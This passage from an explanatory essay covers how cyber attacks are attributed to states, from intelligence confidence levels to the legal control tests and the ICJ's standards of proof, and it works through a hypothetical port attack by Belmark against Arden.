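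The reviewers also criticised the assessment for leaving out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The analysts had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it formally with the other agencies, which left little time to consider such alternatives.

One clause in the secret report was also ambiguous. A senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and concluded that the chosen reading was the one most consistent with it. They did not dispute the report's quality or credibility. The review therefore found that the CIA and FBI had overstated the support for the judgement, but it did not find that the judgement was false.

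There is reason for caution about this review because John Ratcliffe, the CIA director who ordered it, was appointed by Trump, whom the finding had long embarrassed. The CIA also did not coordinate the review with the other agencies. But readers can check the criticism of the confidence level fairly easily by comparing the number of sources with the assessment's own definition of that level. The reviewers also praised much of the assessment, which drew on 173 intelligence reports, and called it defensible overall.

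Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee had been harsher in a report that the government declassified in July 2025. They concluded that the judgements about Putin's preference for Trump did not meet the standards of Directive 203, though they accepted most of the assessment's other findings. The Senate Intelligence Committee had examined the disagreement over confidence in an earlier bipartisan review, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, and thought it reasonable. That is compatible with the CIA's later view that the NSA had the stronger argument. The dispute was over Putin's motives, so it has little bearing on the findings about the hacking itself.

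### Three strong links and a weaker conclusion

The US Intelligence Community describes an attribution as "a series of judgments" on questions such as who the likely perpetrator was, what their motives may have been and whether a foreign government had a role. A conclusion that requires several judgments to be true at once is less probable than any one of them.

Take the chain of inference from digital traces to a state, and suppose Arden's analysts give these probabilities:

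| Judgement | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Probability that all so far are true | UK term for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traces at the port belong to one intruder | 95% | 95% | Almost certain |
| That intruder is a hacking group already known to analysts | 90% | 85.5% | Highly likely |
| The group was working for Belmark | 80% | 68.4% | Likely |

The probability that all three judgements are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. A British analyst would call each judgement at least "highly likely", but all three together only "likely". Multiplying is correct here because each figure assumes that the earlier judgements are true. If 80% were instead the analysts' overall estimate that Belmark was responsible, with all their doubts included, multiplying it by the other two figures would count the earlier doubts twice.

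The chance that Belmark is innocent may be lower than 32%, because the analysts could have matched the intruder with the wrong group and still have the right country, as ESET may have done in Poland. There is a 14.5% chance that at least one of the first two judgements is false. If Belmark was responsible in half of those cases anyway, the overall probability that it was responsible rises to about 76%.

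Separate evidence can raise the probability further. Say Arden intercepts a message that would be five times as likely to exist if Belmark were responsible as if it weren't. The message multiplies the odds by five, from about 2.2 to 1 (68%) to about 11 to 1 (roughly 92%). An intelligence agency with a good source can therefore reasonably be more confident than a security company that has only the malware. But the message has to be genuine and independent of the earlier evidence. An analyst who read it as incriminating only because the malware already pointed to Belmark would be counting the malware twice.

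Confidence levels can't be multiplied in this way, because "high" and "moderate" aren't numbers. A cautious analyst would give a conclusion no more confidence than the weakest step it depends on. Published statements seldom show whether analysts did this. For example, "high confidence" in the statement "we attribute this attack to Belmark with high confidence" could refer to the match with the hacking group, the identification of the group's employer, or both.

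The wording sometimes shows which link a confidence level covers. In the 2017 report, the agencies had high confidence that the GRU used Guccifer 2.0, which links an online persona to a Russian service. They also had high confidence that Putin ordered the campaign, which is a separate link between the campaign and the country's leader. In 2018 the British cyber centre's high confidence covered the links up to the GRU. When the wording is vague, it is safest to apply the confidence level only to the judgement in the same sentence and to treat anything further up the chain as unrated.

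### Why no band is a standard of proof

These terms can only partly be matched with legal standards of proof, which determine how convincing evidence must be before a court or other decision-maker treats a fact as established. "Likely" overlaps numerically with "more likely than not", since both versions of "likely" start at about 55%. "Almost certain" resembles "beyond reasonable doubt", but courts have not fixed a percentage for the stricter standards, so neither "almost certain" nor "highly likely" can be compared with them numerically.

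A likelihood also leaves out the quality of the evidence. Arden's analyst with the single unchecked informant thinks there is a 70% chance that Belmark did it. A court could still reject the case, even though 70% is more than half, because one untested informant is too little evidence. Adding a confidence level helps, but high confidence in a 60% judgement would still not prove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

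The legal requirement may also depend on how a state wants to respond. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a CCDCOE paper that proposes stricter standards for more severe responses. An injured state would need to show only that its attribution was more likely than not before taking countermeasures, but would need "clear and convincing" evidence before using force in self-defence. If states accepted that proposal, the same assessment of "likely" could be enough to justify countermeasures but not the use of force.

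Analysts and courts also answer different questions with different material. An analyst can use a secret source, a country's past behaviour and informed guesses about its leaders' motives, and gives the best answer available by the time a minister needs it. A court decides whether the evidence before it establishes a particular fact, and the accused can normally challenge that evidence. The National Intelligence Council says that its judgements do not imply "proof that shows something to be a fact".

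Directive 203 does not apply to purely law enforcement information. The FBI affidavit against Park Jin Hyok therefore had to satisfy the requirements of a criminal complaint, and an intelligence agency's "high confidence" rating could not have been enough on its own.

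## The legal tests that make conduct a state's own

Suppose Arden's analysts know for certain who wiped the port's software, who paid them and what orders they had. A lawyer must still decide whether international law treats what those people did as Belmark's own conduct.

Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility set out the tests but do not specify how much evidence they require. By default, a state is not responsible for what private people do, even when they are its own citizens acting on its own territory. Each article describes a link between the person who acted and a state. The conduct is the state's own if, and only if, at least one of these links exists.

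*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition, applies the tests to cyber operations in three rules. Rule 15 covers a state's own organs and other bodies with governmental powers, Rule 16 covers organs lent by another state, and Rule 17 covers everyone else. Articles 9 and 10 will rarely matter for cyber operations, since Article 9 deals with private people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, and Article 10 deals with rebels who go on to form a government or a new state.

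### Officers and agencies of the state

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own. A state organ is a person or body that is part of the state's structure, such as a ministry, army or intelligence service. The rule applies to organs of every rank and in every branch of government. It covers the official acts of a village mayor and those of a regional government that the central government has no power to command.

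Chen and colleagues give US Cyber Command, the NSA and Britain's GCHQ as examples of state organs that work in cyber operations. Because an organ's conduct counts as the state's own, some forensic disputes are legally irrelevant, such as whether the GRU or the FSB attacked Poland's energy sites, since both are organs of Russia.

A country's own law usually shows which bodies are its organs, but a government can't escape responsibility for an organ's conduct by denying it that status. If Park Jin Hyok's employer, Chosun Expo, was really a section of North Korean military intelligence, North Korea would be responsible for its conduct even though it was registered as a company.

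The International Court of Justice (ICJ) goes a little further and treats a group outside the official structure as a state organ if the group is in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a government that responds to a cyber emergency by forming a team of officials and private security staff and keeping full authority over it. Few hacker groups are likely to depend on a state that much, since most could find other customers.

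For conduct to be attributed to a state, the official must also have been acting in an official capacity. In the Mallén case of 1927, a US-Mexican claims commission considered two assaults by a Texas deputy constable on a Mexican consul. It attributed to the United States the assault the constable committed while acting as a police officer, but not the one he committed in a private quarrel. Similarly, Chen and colleagues would not attribute hacking to a state if an official did it exclusively for private gain.

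### Companies with public powers

Article 5 covers people and companies that are not state organs but have power under domestic law to do part of the government's work, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners. Their conduct counts as the state's only when it is part of that public role. If a railway company has its own police force, for example, an arrest by that force is the state's act, but a ticket sale by the company is not.

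Chen and colleagues suggest that in cyberspace the rule could apply to a security company contracted for national cyber defence, or to an internet provider legally required to carry out surveillance. Suppose a Belmark statute authorises a telephone company to intercept foreign communications, and the company breaks into a network in Arden to do it. Arden would not have to show that anyone in Belmark's government ordered or supervised the break-in, because the company was using a public power that Belmark had given it.

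This category is narrow because the law must specifically grant the power. A general permission for companies to defend themselves would not count. State ownership isn't enough either. When a state-owned oil company seized an American firm's property in Iran, the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

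Lawyers also disagree about which powers are governmental. In a 2005 dispute between an American investor and Romania, included in a United Nations digest of cases, the arbitrators observed that international law has no common understanding of what "governmental" means. Intercepting communications for an intelligence service almost certainly qualifies, routine maintenance of a ministry's email probably doesn't, and much commercial security work falls between the two.

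Article 6, the counterpart of Rule 16, covers state organs that one state lends to another. If Arden placed a military cyber unit under an ally's exclusive direction to do the ally's governmental work, the unit's operations would be the ally's acts. Sending advisers or taking part in a joint operation would not shift responsibility to the ally.

### Officials who disobey

Under Article 7, a state remains responsible for its organs, and for bodies with governmental powers, even when they exceed their authority or break their orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without permission. The operation is still the state's act, even if the government court-martials the officer.

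The leading case dates from 1929, when a French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible for the killing of a French citizen named Caire. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from him, failed, taken him to a barracks and shot him. The commission reasoned that the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the state had given them. It would have reached the same decision even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

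Spain explained in 1898 that such a rule was needed in practice because, in most cases, nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders. Without the rule, a state could encourage abuses and then disown them. This reasoning applies especially to secret cyber units, because outsiders almost never see their orders.

The rule does not cover purely private conduct, and that boundary could be hard to apply in cyber cases. The officers in the Caire case wanted the money for themselves, yet Mexico was responsible because they had used their position to reach the victim. A hacker shows the victim no uniform or badge, so if a government hacker stole from a foreign bank for personal profit, a tribunal would probably have to look at whose tools and access the hacker had used and whether the theft was connected to the job.

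Article 7 settles only whose act it was. The officer's disobedience may still be relevant to whether the state breached an obligation.

### Instructions and direction

When the hackers are private people without public powers, the main test is Article 8. It attributes their conduct to a state if they acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state.

Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) traces the article's drafting. In 1974 Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's work, proposed covering private people who acted "on behalf of" a state, by which he meant people the state had given a particular task. In 1998 a successor, James Crawford, proposed covering those who acted under a state's instructions or its "direction and control", because express orders for an unlawful operation are so hard to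 find. The Commission then changed "and" to "or". Mačák concludes that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests.

The drafting history supports that reading, but legal practice is less consistent. The Commission's commentary calls the three terms alternatives but then discusses direction and control together, and Crawford later treated those two as a single standard. On either view, the instructions, direction or control must relate to the conduct that broke the law, not just to the hackers' work in general.

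The instructions test is the most straightforward. If Belmark tells a university's IT department to flood the port's website with traffic until it fails, and the department does so, the attack is Belmark's. The order needn't contain every detail. A government that is deliberately vague takes the risk that its hackers will read the order broadly.

But a public appeal isn't an instruction. In 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranian students to expand their attacks on the United States, and militants later seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not regard the appeal as authorisation for that particular operation. Mačák applies the same reasoning to the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia. Even if Russian agents had used chatrooms to incite patriotic hackers, as some suspected, the hackers' attacks would not have become Russia's acts. Shared goals aren't enough either, even when a group's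 targets closely match a government's foreign policy.

Direction is the least developed of the three. Mačák defines it as a continuing relationship in which the state guides people subordinate to it, without necessarily ordering each act expressly. Threats or payments could be evidence of this. The suggested example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Many people suspect the United States and Israel of being behind it, and outside programmers reportedly wrote parts of it without knowing its overall purpose. Their work would have needed more guidance than a single instruction, but the state might not have controlled how they did it.

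This meaning of "direction" is sensible but has little authority behind it. Neither suspected state had officially acknowledged Stuxnet when Mačák wrote, and few international cases have discussed direction. A government that relied on direction alone would be making a fairly risky argument.

### Effective control and overall control

Courts have argued mostly about control, and they have produced two tests. The ICJ set out the "effective control" test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the court to treat the contras' violations of the laws of war as American acts. The court refused, holding that the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. General control over the contras was not enough, even though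 they depended heavily on American help. The court separately held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras.

The court confirmed the test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. The judges rejected the argument that those forces were so dependent on Serbia that they were in effect its organs. They also found that Serbia had neither given instructions for the massacre nor effectively controlled it. A state must have instructed or effectively controlled each operation in which the violations occurred, so a close alliance over several years is not enough.

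Mačák explains that, in practice, a state has effective control if it can determine how an operation begins, how it proceeds and when it ends. It doesn't have to control every wrongful act. Chen and colleagues give the example of a government that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches the intended targets.

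The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal proposed the "overall control" test in 1999, in the war crimes case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Under this test, an organised group's conduct counts as a state's own if the state gives the group support such as money, training or equipment, and also helps to coordinate or plan its activity. The state need not control the particular operation. The chamber kept a stricter standard for individuals and for groups not organised along military lines.

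To see where the tests diverge, suppose a Belmark hacker group called the Lamplighters wiped the port's software. The group has forty members, a commander and disciplinary rules. Belmark's intelligence service pays the members and supplies their malware. Whether the attack is legally Belmark's own depends on what else the service did.

| Further facts | Overall control? | Effective control? |
|---|---|---|
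| The service did nothing more. | No. Money and tools are not enough. | No |
| Its officers met the commander every month to plan campaigns and agree on target industries. The commander chose the port alone. | Yes, if the Lamplighters count as an organised group of the right kind | No. The service did not control the attack on the port. |
| Its officers chose the port, approved the plan, set the date and could stop the attack at any point. | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
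| Its officers held the same monthly meetings, but the Lamplighters were volunteers with no commander or rules. | No. The test does not cover such a group. | No |

The courts would disagree only about the monthly planning with an organised group, but many governments may prefer to work with hackers this way. If the service chose the port and ordered the attack, Arden could also rely on the service's instructions and might not need to argue about control.

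In every version, Belmark's officers are state organs, so paying the hackers and giving them malware are Belmark's acts even if the attack isn't. If the attack isn't Belmark's act, Arden would have to show that the support itself breached an obligation, which may be harder than showing that the attack did.

### Whether cyberspace needs a looser test

Under the effective control test, a state can avoid responsibility by funding a group, sharing its tools and discussing broad aims, then leaving the group to choose when and where to strike. Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that the high thresholds often make it difficult to attribute the work of such proxies to a state. Supporters of a looser test add that the ICJ devised effective control three years before the World Wide Web was proposed, without considering anonymous operations that leave little evidence of who was in charge.

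They can also point out that Article 8 began as a rule about people given a specific task and became broader. The Commission did not insist on the ICJ's test for every situation, and said the necessary degree of control should be judged case by case. Article 55 would allow states to develop a special rule for cyber operations.

The ICJ's main objection to the overall control test, in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, was that it stretches responsibility too far. States should answer for their own conduct, and a government that helps to plan a group's general activity may have had nothing to do with a particular crime. Mačák also worries about escalation, because a looser test for connecting governments with hackers would make it easier to accuse a rival without foundation and would let more of those accusations serve as grounds for countermeasures.

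The Tadić judgment also faces a technical objection. The tribunal was deciding whether the war in Bosnia was international, which affected the rules it could apply to an individual defendant. It was not deciding whether Yugoslavia was responsible for the crimes. The test may suit the first question but not the second.

Many hackers would fall outside the overall control test anyway. Anonymous, for instance, is a loose and changing collection of people with nothing like an army's chain of command. This objection is weaker for a hacking company with managers and a payroll, though such a company may not be the military sort of group the tribunal had in mind. Chen and colleagues point out that some hackers cooperate with a government because they share its ideology or aims, and neither control test captures that relationship well.

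The complaint about evasion is a persuasive reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law has already changed. Mačák thinks it premature to claim that it has, as do Chen and colleagues. The overall control test might also help victims less than its supporters expect, because secret planning meetings can be as hard to discover as secret orders.

States' published positions favour the stricter test, though many states avoid the question. In the positions collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attribution*, Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway expressly require effective control, and Ireland relies on the ICJ's two judgments. The Dutch government calls the threshold high and says that a financial contribution would not meet it. Brazil warns that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations must not become a reason to lower the threshold. Germany does not use the phrase "effective control"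 but requires control over a specific operation or set of operations, while accepting that the state need not understand or influence every technical detail.

Other governments repeat Article 8 without choosing a test. The United States has referred to "a sufficient degree of control" and the United Kingdom to "the requisite degree". Romania refers readers to the decisions of the ICJ and other international courts, but those decisions conflict. These formulas probably let governments decide case by case.

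The main institutional supporter of overall control is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not a state. A passage from the African Union's 2024 position that appears in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 02* affirms the customary rules "subject to the emergence of specific rules of attribution". This allows for a special cyber rule but doesn't endorse one.

### Private hackers who exceed their orders

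The rule is very different when private people disobey. A state that gives lawful instructions to someone outside its structure does not generally accept the risk that the person will carry them out unlawfully. If the person clearly goes beyond the assignment, that conduct is not attributable to the state.

Mačák illustrates this with a government that hires a company to check its own networks for weaknesses, only for the company's employees to use their access to attack another country. Because the government asked only for a security check, the attack is not its act. If its own military officers had received the same assignment and launched the same attack in their official capacity, Article 7 would have made the attack the state's, solely because of their status.

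There are good reasons to treat officials and private contractors differently. An official has power because the state gave it, and the victim often can't tell whether the official is obeying orders. A contractor's only connection to the state may be its instructions, so once it abandons them, there is little basis for attributing its conduct to the state. Still, the difference gives governments an incentive to use outsiders, especially if they can describe the assignment as harmless.

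A company that exercises governmental authority under Article 5 is subject to the same rule as an organ when it disobeys, so the line doesn't depend only on whether the actor is a public employee or a private company. Even an ordinary private group's conduct can remain attributable if it was incidental to the assignment. If Belmark tells hackers to disable the port's booking system and they damage a connected payment system in the process, Belmark can't easily disown the damage. It could probably disown a bank robbery they went on to commit in another city.

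Effective control also limits the exception. If Belmark controls the operation throughout, the hackers' acts in the course of it remain Belmark's even if they ignore a particular instruction. But if a state gives a contractor only a one-off instruction and the contractor ignores it, the contractor's acts may not be attributable to the state.

### Taking responsibility afterwards

Under Article 11, the port operation would become Belmark's own act if its president later took responsibility for it. The state must both acknowledge the conduct and adopt it, so it would not be enough for an official to confirm that hackers attacked the port.

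The ICJ had already found such an adoption in its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. At first the militants' occupation was not Iran's act, though Iran was already in breach for failing to protect the embassy. Then Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and the hostages would remain to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities followed the policy. From that point the court treated the militants as acting for the state.

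A government can adopt an operation through conduct as well as words, if its intention is clear. According to Chen and colleagues, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says a state might do so by using its own cyber capabilities to shield private hackers from attempts to stop them, so that their operation can continue. Ireland would look at "acts of support, approval and/or acquiescence", which seems broader than what the Commission intended, because the Commission regarded verbal approval alone as insufficient.

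A state may adopt only part of an operation. If it clearly accepts the whole, there is good reason to treat the operation as the state's own from the beginning. The Commission also accepted that a state could take responsibility for conduct it had tried to prevent and deeply regretted. Belmark might do this to settle its dispute with Arden quickly, even if the Lamplighters had acted against its wishes. Arden would then no longer have to show that the Lamplighters acted on Belmark's instructions or under its control.

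## How much proof international law asks for

If Belmark's intelligence service ordered the Lamplighters to wipe the port's software, the attack is legally Belmark's. The Articles on State Responsibility set no standard for how sure Arden must be about the order. Chen and colleagues point out that the International Law Commission left this out deliberately.

Lawyers therefore work from ICJ judgments, though the court has never decided a dispute about a cyber operation, and from the views of governments and experts on what a state should know before it acts alone. These two sources are not very consistent with each other.

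### The four standards

International courts have no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four that scholars have seen them use. Each invented example in the table adds to the evidence in the row above, and a judge might well set the thresholds differently.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Example from the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Support the claim unless the other side rebuts it | Login records lead to a server that Belmark's military intelligence rents. |
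| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the evidence on the other side | The malware also matches the service's earlier tools, and Belmark's claim of forgery is less plausible. |
| Clear and convincing | Make the claim highly probable | Account records also identify the hackers as officers of the service. |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no room for rational doubt | Arden also has an authentic written order and the testimony of one of the officers. |

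Preponderance of the evidence means "more likely than not." Prima facie evidence is enough only if nobody rebuts it, so it would rarely decide a contested case. Criminal courts use the strictest standard because they presume the accused is innocent. The ICJ hears disputes between states, not criminal cases, and has been reluctant to use any of these labels.

### Mines, serial numbers and inference

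In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. It argued that Yugoslav ships had done so with Albania's collusion, and that Albania must in any case have known about the mines. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ rejected the collusion claim but accepted that Albania must have known about the mines.

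Britain's evidence of collusion came largely from a former Yugoslav naval officer, and some of it was second-hand. The International Court of Justice held that such a serious charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

Britain had no direct evidence that Albania knew about the mines. The judges refused to presume Albania responsible, or to shift the burden of proof to it, just because the mines were in its waters. But they recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for a foreign victim, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the Court's naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The judges inferred that Albania knew, and held it responsible for failing to warn the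 ships.

This concession made it easier to use indirect evidence, but the inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". A government could therefore build a cyber case from login records and shared code, but it could not ask the ICJ to accept a less certain conclusion on the grounds that the other state held the best evidence.

The reasoning about territory is harder to apply to computer networks, because no government can watch every server within its borders the way Albania could watch a narrow channel from the shore. For instance, the hacked server at the Vladivostok programming school is poor evidence of what the Russian government knew about the attack on Poland.

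In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ assessed evidence that resembles a malware match. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, and claimed self-defence. Before the second attack, an American frigate had struck a mine in the Gulf. The US Navy found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched mines from an Iranian ship. The judges considered this highly suggestive but not conclusive, especially since both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines. They also found too little proof that Iran had fired the missile that hit an American-flagged tanker before the first attack.

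The serial numbers linked mines in the area to Iran's stock, but they did not prove that Iran had laid the one that damaged the frigate. Much malware evidence has the same weakness, because it links a tool to a group without showing who used it in the operation in question.

The Court never said what standard the American evidence had failed to meet. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized this in a separate opinion, noting general agreement only that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence.

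### "Fully conclusive" evidence

The ICJ was more explicit in the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* case. It required "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity and for attributing the acts to the state. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

Genocide also requires an intention to destroy a group, which governments rarely put in writing. The Court was willing to infer that intention from a pattern of conduct, but only if no other inference was reasonable. Martin's *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) explains that the evidence met the Court's standard only for the Srebrenica massacre in the Bosnian case, and for nothing in a later case between Croatia and Serbia. Before the Court's next genocide ruling, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact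 Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the Court's approach to evidence as "structurally designed" to make such findings rare.

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide.

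The Court kept the same formal standard of proof. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic reports in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it again required fully conclusive evidence, with the certainty needed depending on the seriousness of the allegation. He considers this practically indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the judges were "fully convinced" of Myanmar's intent but found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged.

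Milanovic thinks the change was in how flexibly the majority assessed the evidence. In the Balkan cases the Court could rely on the judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal, but here it relied mainly on investigators appointed by the United Nations. One group, a fact-finding mission, had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings. The Court treated these findings with some caution but considered the mission's methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to reports by another UN body, which had collected evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

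The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the violence, so intent to destroy the Rohingya was not the only reasonable inference. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic called the majority's fidelity to the earlier cases "at times skin-deep", but later judged its approach legitimate on the whole. The judges split nine to six, so the "fully conclusive" standard is probably less exact than its wording suggests.

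The judgment suggests that in a cyber case the ICJ might give weight to an outside investigator's report, even if the investigator used a lower standard of proof, provided the methods were good. CERT Polska explained how it linked the hacked servers and routers to Static Tundra, so a judge could assess its reasoning. The British announcement blaming the FSB for the same attack included no evidence.

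The Court also clarified how to deal with rival explanations. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, stresses that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An alternative explanation should have support in the evidence and be incompatible with the accusation. WannaCry's demand for payment, for example, suggests that its makers wanted money, but that doesn't clear North Korea, because people can extort money on a government's behalf. If Belmark claimed that someone had forged the traces at the port, a court would want to see signs of forgery, such as the mismatched compiler data in Olympic Destroyer.

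It is unclear which cyber operations would count as exceptionally grave. Milanovic thinks the fully conclusive standard would also apply to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The charge of collusion in the Corfu Channel case, where mines had killed dozens of people, counted as exceptionally grave, so an accusation that a state had carried out a deadly cyber attack might too. An accusation of delaying ships for three days almost certainly would not. The ICJ would probably require something like clear and convincing evidence for that accusation, although no judgment settles the question.

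### Who has to prove what

The party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. Before the ICJ, Arden would have to prove that Belmark was responsible. Belmark could in principle offer no explanation, but silence would be risky. Just Security argued that Myanmar, for example, had no legal burden to disprove genocidal intent, but that the judges were more likely to infer that intent if Myanmar did not explain the incriminating evidence.

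Some writers would reverse the burden of proof in cyber cases, so that a state would have to prove its innocence whenever an attack came from its infrastructure. They argue that the state has the best access to the relevant machines. In Chen and colleagues' December 2025 report, the Chinese and European contributors both conclude that existing law does not support a reversal. A reversal would also be easy to abuse. Anyone who wanted to cause trouble for Belmark could rent a server there, attack Arden from it and leave Belmark to prove that its officials weren't involved, which would be hard even for an honest government.

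According to the 2015 report by the United Nations expert group, an indication that an operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute the operation to that state. The report added that states should substantiate their accusations of wrongful acts. The wording is cautious and not binding, and "may" leaves room for cases where the origin is strong evidence. An attack from a closed military network, for instance, is far more incriminating than one from a rented server.

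The Chinese team infers from the 2015 report that the accuser must provide the evidence and that prima facie evidence is not enough. This probably reads too much into a single sentence that names no standard of proof. The European team instead points to a state's separate duty to stop an ongoing wrongful operation that uses infrastructure on its territory, whoever launched it.

The two teams also disagree about whether a burden of proof exists outside court. The Chinese team would generally apply it to any dispute between two states, so the victim would have to produce evidence even if no judge heard the case. The European team agrees that accusers should support their claims but considers the burden of proof a rule for courts and tribunals. In practice, the victim usually investigates either way.

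### Acting without a court

Most disputes over cyber operations never reach the ICJ, which can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Arden's officials would have to decide for themselves whether their evidence was good enough to justify a response.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* advises states to act as a reasonable state would in the same or similar circumstances, and to consider how much information they have and how reliable, direct and specific it is. A very good human source can make up for weak technical evidence. This flexibility suits the way intelligence services work, but it gives Arden no threshold of proof, and two reasonable governments could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

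The manual also says that a state should have more confidence in its evidence when the underlying breach is graver, much as Judge Higgins did. That can be difficult in an emergency. If power stations are failing one after another, the government has strong reason to respond before it has had time to investigate.

A government can act reasonably and still blame the wrong state. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state taking countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Under that rule, if Arden suspended its transport treaty with Belmark and Belmark was innocent, even a careful investigation would not excuse Arden.

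The manual's experts disagreed about this result. Some accepted the Commission's strict position, while others would excuse a state that made a reasonable mistake. The strict view protects Belmark, which has done nothing to lose its treaty rights, and it gives Arden a reason to keep investigating. Supporters of an excuse can reply that a careful government should not become a wrongdoer because a third country forged the evidence. The strict view seems closer to existing law, since the Commission's commentary supports it directly.

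### Davis's proposal

In *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, Jeremy Davis finds it paradoxical that international law sets a stricter standard of proof for countermeasures than for self-defence, which can involve military force. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has no excuse, which Davis considers equivalent to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. A state acting in self-defence needs only a reasonable attribution, and the law accepts errors.

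Davis would reverse this by requiring a preponderance of evidence for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for force in self-defence. Chen and colleagues call this kind of sliding scale the prevailing view and cite the Dutch government's position as an example.

To test the proposal, suppose the intruders at the port wiped software and also made the cranes drop containers, killing thirty dockworkers. Everyone agrees that this was an armed attack. Arden's evidence gives a 68% probability that Belmark was responsible. Arden can suspend the transport treaty as a countermeasure or fire a missile at the building where it believes the hackers work. Assume that both responses meet all other legal requirements, such as proportionality, and that Belmark is innocent because another country forged the traces.

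| Rule | Suspending the treaty | Firing the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as Davis describes it | Unlawful, however good the evidence | Excused if blaming Belmark was reasonable |
| Davis's proposal, at 68% | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Davis's proposal, at 92%, after Arden intercepts an apparently incriminating message | Lawful | Probably lawful |

The percentages only roughly match the legal standards, but the example illustrates Davis's complaint. Under the existing rules, Arden might owe Belmark reparation for lost trade but have a legal excuse for killing people in an office. Arden can restore a treaty after discovering its mistake, which is a good reason to require less proof before suspending one.

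But the description of existing law is open to challenge. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for the attacks against it, and a reasonable belief was not enough. If that is the rule, a state that blames the wrong state is liable whether it responds with force or countermeasures, and much of the paradox disappears. Many governments would probably still want to excuse an honest mistake in self-defence, but the judgment offers little support for that.

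Davis's comparison with proof beyond reasonable doubt is also loose. A standard of proof concerns the evidence a state has when it acts, while the rule on countermeasures depends on whether the accused state was responsible. Arden could have overwhelming evidence and still break the law if a skilled forgery led it to blame the wrong state, yet it would stay within the law if it guessed correctly on almost no evidence. The practical effect may be similar, though, since a cautious government will wait for very strong evidence to avoid liability.

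The proposal would also shift the cost of mistakes to Belmark. Arden could lawfully suspend the treaty despite a 49% chance that Belmark was innocent. If Belmark was innocent, its exporters would lose money because of someone else's attack. One solution would be to excuse Arden but require it to compensate Belmark. Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility already leaves open the possibility of compensation when a state has a valid excuse for breaking an obligation.

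Davis's scale is also in tension with the *Tallinn Manual*, although Chen and colleagues present the manual's advice as consistent with a sliding scale based on the response. The manual ties the necessary confidence to the gravity of the breach, while Davis ties the proof to the severity of the response. Graver breaches usually draw more severe responses, but the two standards diverge when a state responds mildly to a grave attack. If Arden only suspends the treaty after the thirty deaths, Davis would require a preponderance of evidence, but the *Tallinn Manual* would call for much more confidence because the accusation is so grave.

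Davis's approach is better for deciding whether a response is lawful, because a wrongly accused state suffers the response, not the original attack. The manual's approach makes more sense for the accusation itself, because falsely accusing a country of killing thirty people does serious damage even if no countermeasures follow.

### Whether there is a minimum

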